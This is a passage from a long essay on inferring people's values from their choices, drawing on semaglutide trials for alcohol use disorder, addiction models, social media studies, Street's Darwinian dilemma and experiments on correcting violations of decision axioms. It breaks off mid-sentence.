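Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, gave weekly injections of semaglutide or placebo to 108 Danish patients who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. All were also offered therapy. Over 26 weeks, heavy drinking fell from about 17 days in 30 in both groups to about 5 with semaglutide and about 9 with placebo. Craving scores fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and by 6.1 with placebo.

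In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 48 people who weren't seeking treatment or trying to drink less. Even at low doses, semaglutide reduced their weekly craving. They drank on as many days as before, but drank less on those days.

The table also includes two other trials. *Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?* describes a trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, and AJMC (2026) reports on one of semaglutide tablets.

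| Trial | Improved more than with placebo | No clear difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Exenatide | Brain response to pictures of alcohol | Days of heavy drinking |
| Semaglutide injections, Hendershot and colleagues | Weekly craving, drinks per drinking day | Number of drinking days, average drinks per day |
| Semaglutide injections, Klausen and colleagues | Days of heavy drinking, craving, total alcohol | Days without alcohol, cigarettes per day |
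| Semaglutide tablets | Days of heavy drinking, craving in daily life | Craving provoked in the laboratory, average drinks per day |

The drug may not work by reducing wanting. In Klausen and colleagues' trial, 57% of patients on semaglutide felt nauseous, compared with 7% on placebo, and people who feel sick may drink less for that reason alone. Klausen and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because the side effects were mostly temporary. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) treats the question as open and notes that nobody knows whether the benefits last after treatment ends.

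Many patients could also have guessed from nausea which treatment they were getting, and this could have influenced how much they said they drank. A blood marker of alcohol use fell in the semaglutide group, which supports that group's reports of drinking less. The marker didn't change on average in the placebo group, although those patients also reported drinking much less. Some of the reported improvement may therefore not have happened, but semaglutide's advantage over placebo seems real.

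The patients in Copenhagen had already asked for help with the want that the drug weakened. Their judgement before treatment agreed with their behaviour during it, so there is little reason to think that the drug imposed someone else's values on them. Hendershot and colleagues' participants had not asked for help. They might have been pleased to crave alcohol less, or indifferent, or sorry to enjoy an evening out less. Asking them afterwards would help, but a person who no longer wants something isn't an impartial judge of whether it was worth wanting. The drug can also weaken wants that nobody complained about. In Klausen and colleagues' trial, 24% of patients on semaglutide developed an aversion to some foods.

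### Hunger, pain and arousal

Hunger, pain, craving and sexual arousal can alter what people want, as some medications can. The economist George Loewenstein described a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how these states will affect them, and people in one of these states underestimate how much it is affecting them now.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this in 1998 by asking office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The researchers also varied the time of day the snack would arrive. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over a healthy one.

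| | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Would be hungry when the snack arrived | 78% | 56% |
| Would not be hungry when the snack arrived | 42% | 26% |

The difference between the rows is sensible, since people want different food when they are hungry. The difference between the columns is harder to justify. Today's hunger raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 16 to 22 percentage points, even though it will be gone in a week.

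Experience doesn't remove the effect of people's current state on how they judge future choices. Loewenstein and colleagues asked people in treatment for heroin addiction to put a price on an extra dose of their replacement drug, to take five days later. The patients, who had felt that craving come and go hundreds of times, gave a higher price when asked just before their regular dose than just after it. In another experiment, Ariely and Loewenstein asked male students whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know. Average agreement was 88 out of 100 when the students were calm and 69 when they were aroused.

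A 1984 study of childbirth shows why people shouldn't automatically trust what they want when they are calm. A month before giving birth, most of the women preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour many of them wanted it, and a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid it. But a woman in labour knows more about the pain than she did when she made her plan, and perhaps more than she will remember a month later. The women may have valued both an unmedicated birth and freedom from severe pain all along, with each state making one of these easier to appreciate.

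### Two economic models of addiction

Economists disagree about whether an addict's choices show what the addict prefers. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that they do. In their model, past consumption builds up a stock that fades over time. A larger stock makes the person worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more attractive. The person knows this and smokes only if the pleasure is worth the future harm, including being more addicted.

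This theory may sound absurd, but it can be tested. It predicts that people who plan ahead will smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year, because smoking now makes it harder to go without later. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found this pattern in American data in 1994. However, the usual test doesn't distinguish addictive goods well from others. When Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied it to other goods in 2004, the results indicated that people were rationally addicted to milk.

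In 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed that smokers who keep planning to quit tomorrow, and keep failing to, would respond to future prices in much the same way as Becker and Murphy's smokers, so the same purchases fit both accounts. If smokers are like Becker and Murphy's, the government has no reason to protect them from themselves, but if they are like Gruber and Kőszegi's, a tax of a dollar or more per pack could make them better off by their own standards.

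In a 2004 model by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, some drug use is a mistake. A person is normally in a "cold" mode and weighs all the consequences. But cues such as a familiar bar can trigger a "hot" mode, in which the person uses the drug even if they had decided to abstain. Each use makes the person more sensitive to cues and so raises the chance of entering the hot mode, while each period of abstinence lowers it.

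The person knows about this weakness and tries to manage it. Suppose a recovering drinker would enjoy an evening at the pub 5 units more than an evening at home, and a relapse would leave them 20 units worse off. If the chance of relapse is 40% at the pub and 5% at home, the pub is worth 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −3 and home is worth 0 − 0.05 × 20 = −1, so the drinker stays at home. Someone who could reliably order lemonade at the pub would have little reason to do this, unless the temptation itself were unpleasant. The model explains why addicts pay for rehabilitation, avoid old friends and ask others to hold their money, but sometimes use the drug anyway.

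Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode is probably too absolute. Robinson and Berridge point out that addicts can often resist an urge, and that they respond to rewards and threats. They compare addiction to severe hunger, which a person can withstand many times before giving in. Bernheim and Rangel also assume that use in the hot mode is a mistake, though they allow that an addict in the cold mode may reasonably choose to use the drug. They state that assumption explicitly, but the addict's behaviour alone can't establish it.

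### Products built to hold attention

If people use a product more than they would like, they should welcome help in using it less. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this with about 2,000 American smartphone users in an experiment published in 2022. Some participants received an app that let them set daily time limits for social media and other distracting apps. Most of them set limits without being paid to, and the group as a whole spent about 22 minutes a day less on the distracting apps than the control group, a reduction of 16%.

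The researchers paid another group to cut down for three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted. In the three weeks afterwards, they still used them 19 minutes a day less, as one would expect if use is partly a habit. From both results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which implies that people would choose most of their use even with perfect self-control. The estimate depends on the researchers' economic model, and the participants had volunteered for a study of screen time during the first months of the pandemic.

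Companies usually decide what to show people by predicting what they will click on, share or reply to, which amounts to following their revealed preferences. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared this with stated preferences in a 2023 audit of Twitter, published in 2025. They showed users posts the algorithm had picked for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed, and asked about each one. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones. Users didn't prefer the algorithm's political picks, which also made them feel worse about their political opponents.

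For posts in general, though, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so clicks are some evidence of what people want. Stated preferences have problems too. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, there was less anger, but possibly more content that users already agreed with. Some people may have said they wanted calmer posts because that seemed the right thing to say.

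A person can also wish something didn't exist and still use it without any failure of self-control. For a 2023 working paper, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. The averages were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which by the usual economic reasoning means the students benefited a lot from the platforms. But when asked about deactivating everyone's accounts at their college, including their own, the students would have paid an average of $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram.

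These answers are consistent, because being the only one without TikTok is different from living where nobody has it. Like Erna, who leaves the last apple in the basket, the students are responding to more than the object in front of them. They may value the company of their friends, which for now they can get only through the app. An observer would conclude that they loved TikTok if he saw only their hours of use, and might diagnose an addiction if he heard only their complaints.

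### What brain measurements can settle

Brain scans can't tell us which of a person's wants express their values, but Zhu argues that brain measurements can help in narrower ways. When two models predict the same choices but different brain activity, researchers can measure that activity to see which model is closer to the truth. They can also detect when cues affect someone, which people find hard to report later. And if researchers understand the mechanism behind a choice, they have better grounds for predicting what people will do in new circumstances.

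Even this much requires researchers to show that the signal tracks the same quantity in different people and tasks, and to rule out other models that would explain it equally well. In the exenatide trial, the drug reduced activity in a reward area of the brain when patients saw pictures of alcohol, but it didn't reduce heavy drinking in the group as a whole. A researcher who had only the scans might have concluded that the drug worked.

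Perfect measurements would still leave a gap. Zhu sets out a simple model in which people act on a mixture of long-run and short-run concerns:

utility acted on = λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility

Here λ is the weight of long-run concerns at that moment. Suppose a drink is worth −10 to someone in the long run and +8 in the short run. If λ is 0.6, the drink has a utility of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 8 = −2.8, and they refuse it. If the smell of whisky lowers λ to 0.3, the drink has a utility of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 8 = 2.6, and they accept it. Brain measurements might one day show that λ fell at exactly that moment, but it would still be a normative assumption that the long-run utility is the one that counts.

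Hardly anyone would object to that assumption in the drinker's case. But suppose someone calmly resolves to give nothing to charity, then meets a hungry child and hands over $50. Here too, immediate feelings have overruled a long-term plan, and a scan might look much the same. Many people would say the gift, not the plan, showed what this person cared about.

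## Evolutionary arguments about where values come from

The desire for a drink and the urge to help a hungry child both evolved long before the person who feels them was born. Economists usually take preferences as given, but Burnham points out that natural selection produced them. A person may therefore wonder whether their wants serve anything they care about or are only left over from what helped their ancestors have children.

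### Many drives instead of one

Natural selection spreads traits that lead to more surviving descendants, but few people want descendants above all else. Couples use contraception, and American sperm banks pay men to donate, though a man who wanted descendants most would gladly pay to do it. People want food, sex, warmth, status, company and the safety of the children they already have.

A general wish for descendants would only help an animal that could work out how to fulfil it. Someone who eats a berry tastes it at once, but any effect on how many grandchildren they have takes decades to appear, and by then nobody could trace it to the berry. An animal that likes ripe fruit will eat it without knowing any of this. Drives also came before judgments about reasons. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that animals presumably tended to help their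 offspring long before any of them could judge that they had a reason to.

The taste for sweetness shows how such a drive can succeed and fail. In wild fruit, sweetness indicates ripeness and energy, so ancestors who liked it ate better. Cats, which live on meat, have lost a working gene for the sweet receptor and can't taste sugar. People still like the taste itself, but it's a good guide to nourishment only where the two go together, as they do in wild fruit. A can of cola contains about 35 grams of sugar, nearly as much as two apples, and a diet cola tastes just as sweet with almost no energy in it.

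Other animals make similar mistakes. Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it exaggerates the features an animal responds to.

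Biologists say that a drive misfires when it no longer has the effect that made selection favour it. A misfire needn't be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes how sympathy could have evolved in small groups. If people rarely met outsiders, caring about everyone they met would have done them little harm. The same disposition now leads people to send money to strangers on another continent. Judged by its effect on reproduction, this is as much a misfire as drinking cola, but few donors would want to lose their sympathy for strangers.

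### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, asked what kind of happiness would best guide someone towards the things that helped their ancestors reproduce. In their model, a forager looks at the surroundings and chooses the action that would bring the most happiness on average. That choice and luck determine how much fruit the forager gets, and the amount of fruit determines how happy they are. "Fruit" stands for many goals, including wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and family. Selection favours the link between fruit and happiness that leads foragers to collect the most fruit.

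If happiness had no limits, any link between fruit and happiness would work as long as more fruit meant more happiness. But Rayo and Becker assume that happiness has a highest and a lowest level, because a brain is finite, and that people can't distinguish between options they expect to make them almost equally happy.

Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and the forager can't notice differences smaller than 0.1. One valley yields 50 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 48, and both yields follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, average happiness is 0.50 in the first valley and 0.48 in the second, so the forager can't tell which is better. Now suppose happiness is 1 for at least 50 pieces and 0 for anything less. The first valley yields at least 50 pieces half the time and the second does about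 34% of the time, so average happiness is 0.50 and 0.34, a difference the forager can notice.

Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, a sudden step like this is the best possible link. As the forager's perception improves, the best place for the step approaches the average result of the best available action.

The step also has to move when conditions change. If a wet year raises the yields to 80 and 78, the forager will collect more than 50 pieces in either valley, so a step at 50 no longer helps them choose. Rayo and Becker compare the moving step to the pupil, which adjusts to the light so that the eye can keep detecting small differences.

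Where the step should be depends on what predicts the next result. If the forager's luck or skill drifts gradually, the best benchmark is their own previous result. If everyone shares the same weather, other people's results help to separate the forager's choices from the conditions. With both, the benchmark is:

own previous result + others' average now − others' previous average

Suppose a forager collected 40 pieces last year, when others averaged 60. This year the forager collects 50 and the others average 75. The benchmark is 40 + 75 − 60 = 55, so the forager is unhappy despite having ten more pieces than before. If the results are the same next year, the benchmark will be 50 + 75 − 75 = 50, and the forager will be content, although the others will still collect much more.

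### Satisfaction as a guide to values

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn what they value by noticing what satisfies them. In the model, people are equally happy on average in good times and bad, because the benchmark adjusts to their circumstances. Once they choose well, only luck still affects their happiness. Delight in a new job would fade whatever the job was, so losing it within a year doesn't show that someone never really valued the work. Dopamine cells adapt to expected rewards in a similar way.

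Satisfaction is more useful for comparing options available at the same time, which is its purpose in the model. Even then, it ranks them by how well they serve goals that once helped people reproduce, and a person may care more about something else, such as finishing a novel that nobody will read.

The model treats happiness as a single quantity with only two levels, although real happiness has more. It also describes the feelings that selection would eventually have produced among hunter-gatherers, so it applies today only if people still have those feelings. Rayo and Becker get the sudden step between the two levels partly because they assume that extreme happiness is no harder on the body than moderate happiness. If extremes are harder on the body, the step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve that still rises most steeply around the benchmark.

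People also don't always adapt as fully as the model predicts. In 2004 Richard Lucas and colleagues reported that Germans who had lost their jobs and found work again were still, on average, less satisfied with life than before they became unemployed. Rayo and Becker show that a moving benchmark would have been useful, which is a reason to suspect that fading satisfaction is weak evidence about values, but not a reason to ignore dissatisfaction that lasts for years.

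### Street's Darwinian dilemma

People don't only feel satisfied or dissatisfied. They also judge that some things are worth wanting, and selection may have shaped these judgements too. Street uses this possibility against realism about value, the view that some things are worth wanting or doing regardless of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

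1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be worthwhile.
2. If realism is true, this influence either has some relation to the truth about what is worthwhile, or has none.
3. If it has none, most of our judgements are probably wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it has one, our ancestors must have reproduced more because they grasped these truths, but there is a better explanation of why we judge as we do.
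5. Realism therefore leads either to an implausible scepticism or to bad science.

Street supports the first premise by pointing out that almost everyone thinks survival is worth pursuing, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that people who help us deserve help in return. A species could have believed the reverse, for example that kindness is a reason to harm the person who showed it, but it wouldn't have lasted long. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others who have groomed them or shared food.

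Street argues that people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than opinions. In her view, natural selection shaped these tendencies, which then influenced people's considered judgements. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the cubs' mothers soon accept the males as mates. If humans had evolved more like lions, their considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

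Street admits that parts of this history are speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about it. The argument works only if selection influenced the content of people's judgements very widely, which is harder to show than an influence on some of them.

To support the third premise, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and who would arrive only by luck. The obvious reply is that people can correct for selection's influence by thinking about their values. Street answers that reflection always tests some evaluative judgements against others. If selection distorted all of them, comparing them with each other won't reveal the correct ones.

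The fourth premise is that these judgements were useful because of what they led people to do, whether or not they were true. Noticing a fire or a predator helps people avoid being harmed by it, but a truth about what is worthwhile can't harm anyone in that way. Parents who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because they did so, and saying that they were also right adds nothing to the explanation. The same kind of explanation covers judgements that many people now reject. Favouring one's own group may have directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it, which would explain why the tendency is common without supposing that outsiders matter less.

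Street concludes that truths about value depend on people's attitudes. On one view of this kind, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their evaluative judgements against each other. Natural selection's influence then doesn't undermine people's knowledge of value, because selection shaped many of the attitudes that these truths depend on. People can still be wrong about value. For example, someone who thinks outsiders matter less is mistaken if that judgement wouldn't survive the test.

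### Can realists explain the match?

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, defends realism by explaining how people's beliefs could match independent truths even if neither produced the other. According to *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, he starts from the claim that survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good". Selection led people to value things that promote survival. If survival is good, those things will often be good too, so many of people's beliefs about what is good will be true. Philosophers call this a third-factor account because a third thing, here survival, connects the beliefs with the truths.

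Evolution would have led people to believe that survival is good even if it were not, which is a problem for realists who rely on their moral intuitions. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, compares them to a colour-blind person who tries to restore trust in their colour judgements by looking again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if the belief is true, it is true only because selection happened to favour something good, and a belief that is true by accident may not amount to knowledge.

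But it may be unfair to forbid realists from using any evaluative belief. Nobody can show that eyesight is generally reliable without looking at something. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that the hard problem is justifying our most basic faculties without relying on them, that evolution adds little to this problem, and that Street's own view faces it too. The colour-blind person has independent evidence of their defect, such as a failed test. Evolutionary history shows that selection didn't favour beliefs about value for being true, but we can't conclude from this that people are mistaken unless we already have some idea of what the truths about value are.

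David Copp ties moral truth to what societies need, which makes its match with evolved values less accidental. If moral truths are about what allows a society to survive, cooperate and keep the peace, then selection among social animals would have pushed people roughly towards them. Street replies that Copp's theory seems plausible to people because they evolved to find these things important, so its agreement with their other evolved judgements is unsurprising.

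### How far reasoning can get from its starting point

William FitzPatrick thinks realists concede too much when they accept the first premise. People can understand quantum physics, although understanding it would not have helped our ancestors. They do this by training general abilities that evolved for other purposes, and FitzPatrick argues that they can do the same with moral questions. Someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong can point to the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. If these facts make trafficking wrong, and the person believes it is wrong because they understand this, then natural selection does not fully explain the belief.

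Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that bees clever enough to have duties could also ask whether they had good reason to follow their instincts. Some human beliefs seem to have resulted from this sort of questioning. For example, it's hard to see how natural selection alone would lead some people to conclude that people should stop having children.

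McKay answers that a person can't begin to reflect on right and wrong without already having some sense of what makes actions right or wrong, and asks where that sense could come from if not from evolution. A scientist with bad data can't get good results by thinking harder about it. McKay thinks culture doesn't solve the problem, because moral ideas can spread by bringing a group wealth, children or military success, whether or not they are true. FitzPatrick objects that McKay assumes the starting judgements are bad, which is what the argument was supposed to show. McKay replies that the argument assumes only that they are *likely* to be misleading.

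Reasoning can take people far from the values they started with, as when they extend their sympathy from neighbours to strangers and then to animals. But reaching values that selection never favoured doesn't prove that the original ones were sound. If people's first concern for their neighbours had nothing to do with the truth, applying it more consistently wouldn't connect it to the truth.

### Whether an evolved value is one's own

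People can find out what they value without settling all of this dispute. Suppose a mother learns that parental love spread because loving parents left more descendants. This helps explain why she loves her daughter, and it would be odd to take it as evidence that she doesn't. Nor does it show that she secretly cares about spreading her genes, since an adoptive mother can love her daughter just as much.

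The origin of a preference matters more when the preference depends on a belief. A manager might favour applicants from his home town because they seem more trustworthy to him. If he learns that people tend to trust members of their own group, he has less reason to believe his impression, and so less reason for the preference. If he simply cares more about people from his home town, he has no such belief to correct, though he may still decide that he doesn't want to care more about them.

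Some philosophers have tried to use the origins of values to decide which ones to keep. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains away the belief that people may favour their own families, but that concern for everyone's good comes from reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could equally explain away impartial concern as sympathy that evolved in small groups and now misfires. If such an explanation is enough to discredit a value, it discredits both, so a person who uses it only against the value they already dislike is relying mostly on that dislike.

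People also have to examine their values with faculties that evolved. A realist may worry that these faculties carry the same distortions as the values they examine. This matters less to someone who wants to know their own values, because their evolved attitudes are part of what they are trying to understand. If humans had evolved more like lions, they might have approved of infanticide even after careful reflection. A realist could say that they were terribly mistaken about morality, but they would not necessarily have been wrong about what they valued.

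They could still be wrong about it in other ways. FitzPatrick notes that natural selection did not favour knowing the truths in Street's theory any more than knowing the realist's. Our ancestors benefited from finding food and allies, but they had little use for knowing what they would think after testing all their judgements against each other. Evolution therefore doesn't guarantee that people know their own values, and the participants who defended answers they had never given suggest that people can be wrong about even simpler things about themselves.

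### The standard behind the word "hacked"

Cola can hack a person's appetite only if the appetite has a proper purpose. In evolutionary terms, that purpose could be whatever the appetite did to help the person's ancestors survive and reproduce.

Hardly anyone would accept this standard after seeing its implications. Contraception would be a hack of sexual desire, adoption could be a hack of parental love, and giving to distant strangers would be a hack of sympathy. Some ugly behaviour would also count as working properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a tendency to kill stepchildren is probably an adaptation in some species, and that even if humans had evolved a similar tendency for similar reasons, this would be no argument for acting on it.

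People who call cola a hack but not contraception must be using a different standard. They probably care about their health and about being able to have sex without having a child, and judge each product by whether it helps. That is a sensible way to use the word, but it requires them to know some of their values already, so they can't find those values by first removing every hacked want.

Evolution can still suggest which preferences to examine. Sweetness and nourishment used to come together, but factories can now sell one without the other, so it makes sense for a cola drinker to ask which they wanted. Someone who wanted energy for a long walk made a mistake if they bought diet cola, but someone who just likes the taste, and has thought about the harm to their teeth, got what they wanted.

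## Experiments in which people correct their own inconsistencies

A walker who bought diet cola for energy will probably admit the mistake after reading the label. A mistake is harder to identify when someone's choices conflict, because an observer can't tell which choice the person would want to keep. Economists can guess without asking, but the most direct method is to show people the conflict and let them change any of their choices.

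MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave people decisions in which they were likely to violate the axioms of decision theory, discussed the violations with them and let them choose again. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite this work as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But people talking to an expert on decisions may change an answer because they assume the expert is right or want to avoid an argument.

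### The Allais choices

Independence has been more controversial than transitivity. The earlier example with a certain $2,400 goes back to a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1952 to challenge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) gives them in dollars, and we can picture them as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
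|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Option D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them a millionaire for certain. They also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost equal and D's prize is five times as large. Together, these preferences violate independence, because the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and on those tickets both options in each pair pay the same.

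Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of *u*. Then:

- Preferring A to B means that 1 > 0.10*u* + 0.89, so *u* is less than 1.1.
- Preferring D to C means that 0.10*u* > 0.11, so *u* is more than 1.1.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, was building a theory of rational choice on a version of this principle, but he violated it when Allais questioned him. After thinking about it, Savage changed his mind and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais did not think Savage's original choices were a mistake. Mongin (2019) argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant the choices to show what a rational and very prudent person could want, although most economists later treated them as evidence of how people behave.

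### Arguments from both sides

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked whether other people would follow Savage once they understood his reasoning. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money, and 17 made Allais's choices, which violate the independence axiom. These 17 then read a defence of the axiom, while the others read a defence of Allais's choices. When they all chose again, violating the axiom was still the most common response.

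Humphrey and Kruse repeated this experiment with 147 volunteers from a German university, who played for real money. Reading their arguments changed many people's choices, but the number who violated independence only rose from 60 to 61. At first, people violated the axiom in both directions. Afterwards, 50 made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones, which nobody had defended.

Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people switched from satisfying the axiom to making Allais's choices, and only 16 switched the other way. But more people had read Allais's argument. It persuaded 31 of its 87 readers (36%), while the argument for independence persuaded 32 of 60 (53%).

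Each argument therefore persuaded a good share of the people who read it, so a changed answer is hard to interpret. The person may have recognised a mistake, or may have been persuaded by the latest argument and would be persuaded by the next one too. In a separate experiment, Kruse showed some people both arguments, and they were about as likely to switch as people who saw only the opposing one, which suggests that people weren't simply obeying the only advice they had received. Just over half of the 147 participants stayed on the same side, with 54 satisfying independence both times and 28 violating it both times.

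### Choosing a rule before breaking it

Researchers can reduce the influence of an expert's argument by letting people choose a rule before they know they will break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw six rules, including transitivity and independence, as pictures in which coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied automatically or to choose for themselves. Their decision could affect their pay. Suppose a random draw selected transitivity, and a person had just chosen A over B and B over C. If they had accepted the rule, they would automatically get A instead of C. Otherwise, they would choose between A and C themselves.

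Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time. Some people might have done this to please the researchers or save effort, so Nielsen and Rehbeck included six control rules, each the opposite of a standard one. For someone who prefers A to B and B to C, the opposite of transitivity picks C over A. Participants accepted the control rules only about 10% of the time, although these rules looked similar and would have saved just as much effort.

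They then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't seem to help people follow it. They broke the rules they had accepted in 30% of cases and the rules they had declined in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. For example, someone might have had three lotteries to choose from:

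- Black: a 20% chance of $10.
- Grey: a 40% chance of $6.
- White: a 20% chance of $7.

Suppose a person is offered three options, black, grey and white. White is plainly worse than black, and may make black look good by comparison. If the person picks black from all three but grey when white isn't available, they break a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the experiment, participants saw both of their choices on a screen beside the rule, with an explanation of which option the rule would have selected. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and their new answers could also determine their pay.

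In 468 such conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time and dropped the rule 13% of the time. They left the conflict in place 37% of the time, and the other 3% were mostly changes that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the original choices in that 47% as mistakes, since people corrected them when they could see both the rule and what it implied.

People who left a conflict unresolved may have been tired. Participants left 31% of their first conflicts with a rule unresolved and 40% of their last, though this increase could be chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts, and the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. But it can be reasonable to keep both a rule and an exception to it, as people do when they value honesty but tell a friend that a burnt dinner was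 delicious.

### What the control rules reveal

Some participants accepted a control rule and then broke it, which produced 124 conflicts. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of these conflicts and dropped the rule in 35%. Some people will apparently change their choices to fit almost any rule they have accepted, so we can't count every revision towards a sensible rule as the discovery of a mistake.

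This problem was worse in a second experiment, which Nielsen and Rehbeck ran online with 500 people to test only the independence axiom. Participants accepted independence 75% of the time and its opposite 25% of the time. But when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite.

Online participants also answered puzzles that often draw a quick wrong answer. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% and 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). People who kept the axiom also made their first click sooner than those who dropped it (after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41), perhaps because they were surer of what they wanted. These results don't suggest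 that careful thought leads people to independence. One participant reported switching back to the rule on exactly the most difficult choices, so some people may use a rule to settle questions on which they have no firm preference.

### Which rules people return to

Bayle and colleagues reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis on the original data, got the same results and found no errors in the code. They then tested whether the results held for each rule separately. The table shows how often people in the laboratory changed their choices to fit a rule they had broken, and how often they did the same for the opposite rule.

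| Rule | What it requires | Changed to fit the rule | Changed to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Someone who picks A over B always does | 79% | 43% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 78% | 14% |
| Transitivity | Someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C | 66% | 0% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share with another shared part doesn't change the choice | 55% | 25% |
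| Independence | Someone who picks A over B still does after mixing each with C in the same proportions | 34% | 24% |
| Dominance | If A always gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount, pick A | 29% | 44% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck counted every violation separately, so people who broke many rules had more influence on the result. Bayle and colleagues gave people equal weight within each rule. With this weighting, people revised their choices significantly more often for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

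That doesn't show that people disregarded the other four rules. They corrected violations of consistency as often as violations of other rules, but hardly anyone had accepted the opposite rule, and the 43% in the table comes from only seven conflicts. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison needs a larger sample. The evidence against independence is stronger, because the online experiment was much larger and still found no difference.

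Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the original finding, but the effect was less than half as large as in the laboratory, where the corresponding figures were 71% and 17%.

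The new participants also accepted rules rather freely. 78% accepted the standard rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both, even though the two rules contradict each other. Many of those who accepted both probably hadn't understood the rules or weren't paying attention. Even for one of the two rules with the best support, most violations remained after people had a chance to correct them.

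### Breaking a rule on purpose

Presenting sensible rules alongside absurd ones may make the sensible ones look better. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) therefore left out the control rules in a similar experiment in Bonn, reported in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They called each rule a "choice assistant" and let people revise all their choices related to it together, whether or not there was a conflict. The 237 main participants accepted 61% of the four rules on average, and acceptance ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence.

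Herweg and colleagues also wanted people to see why they might break a rule. They showed what two lotteries would pay on the same draw, as in this example:

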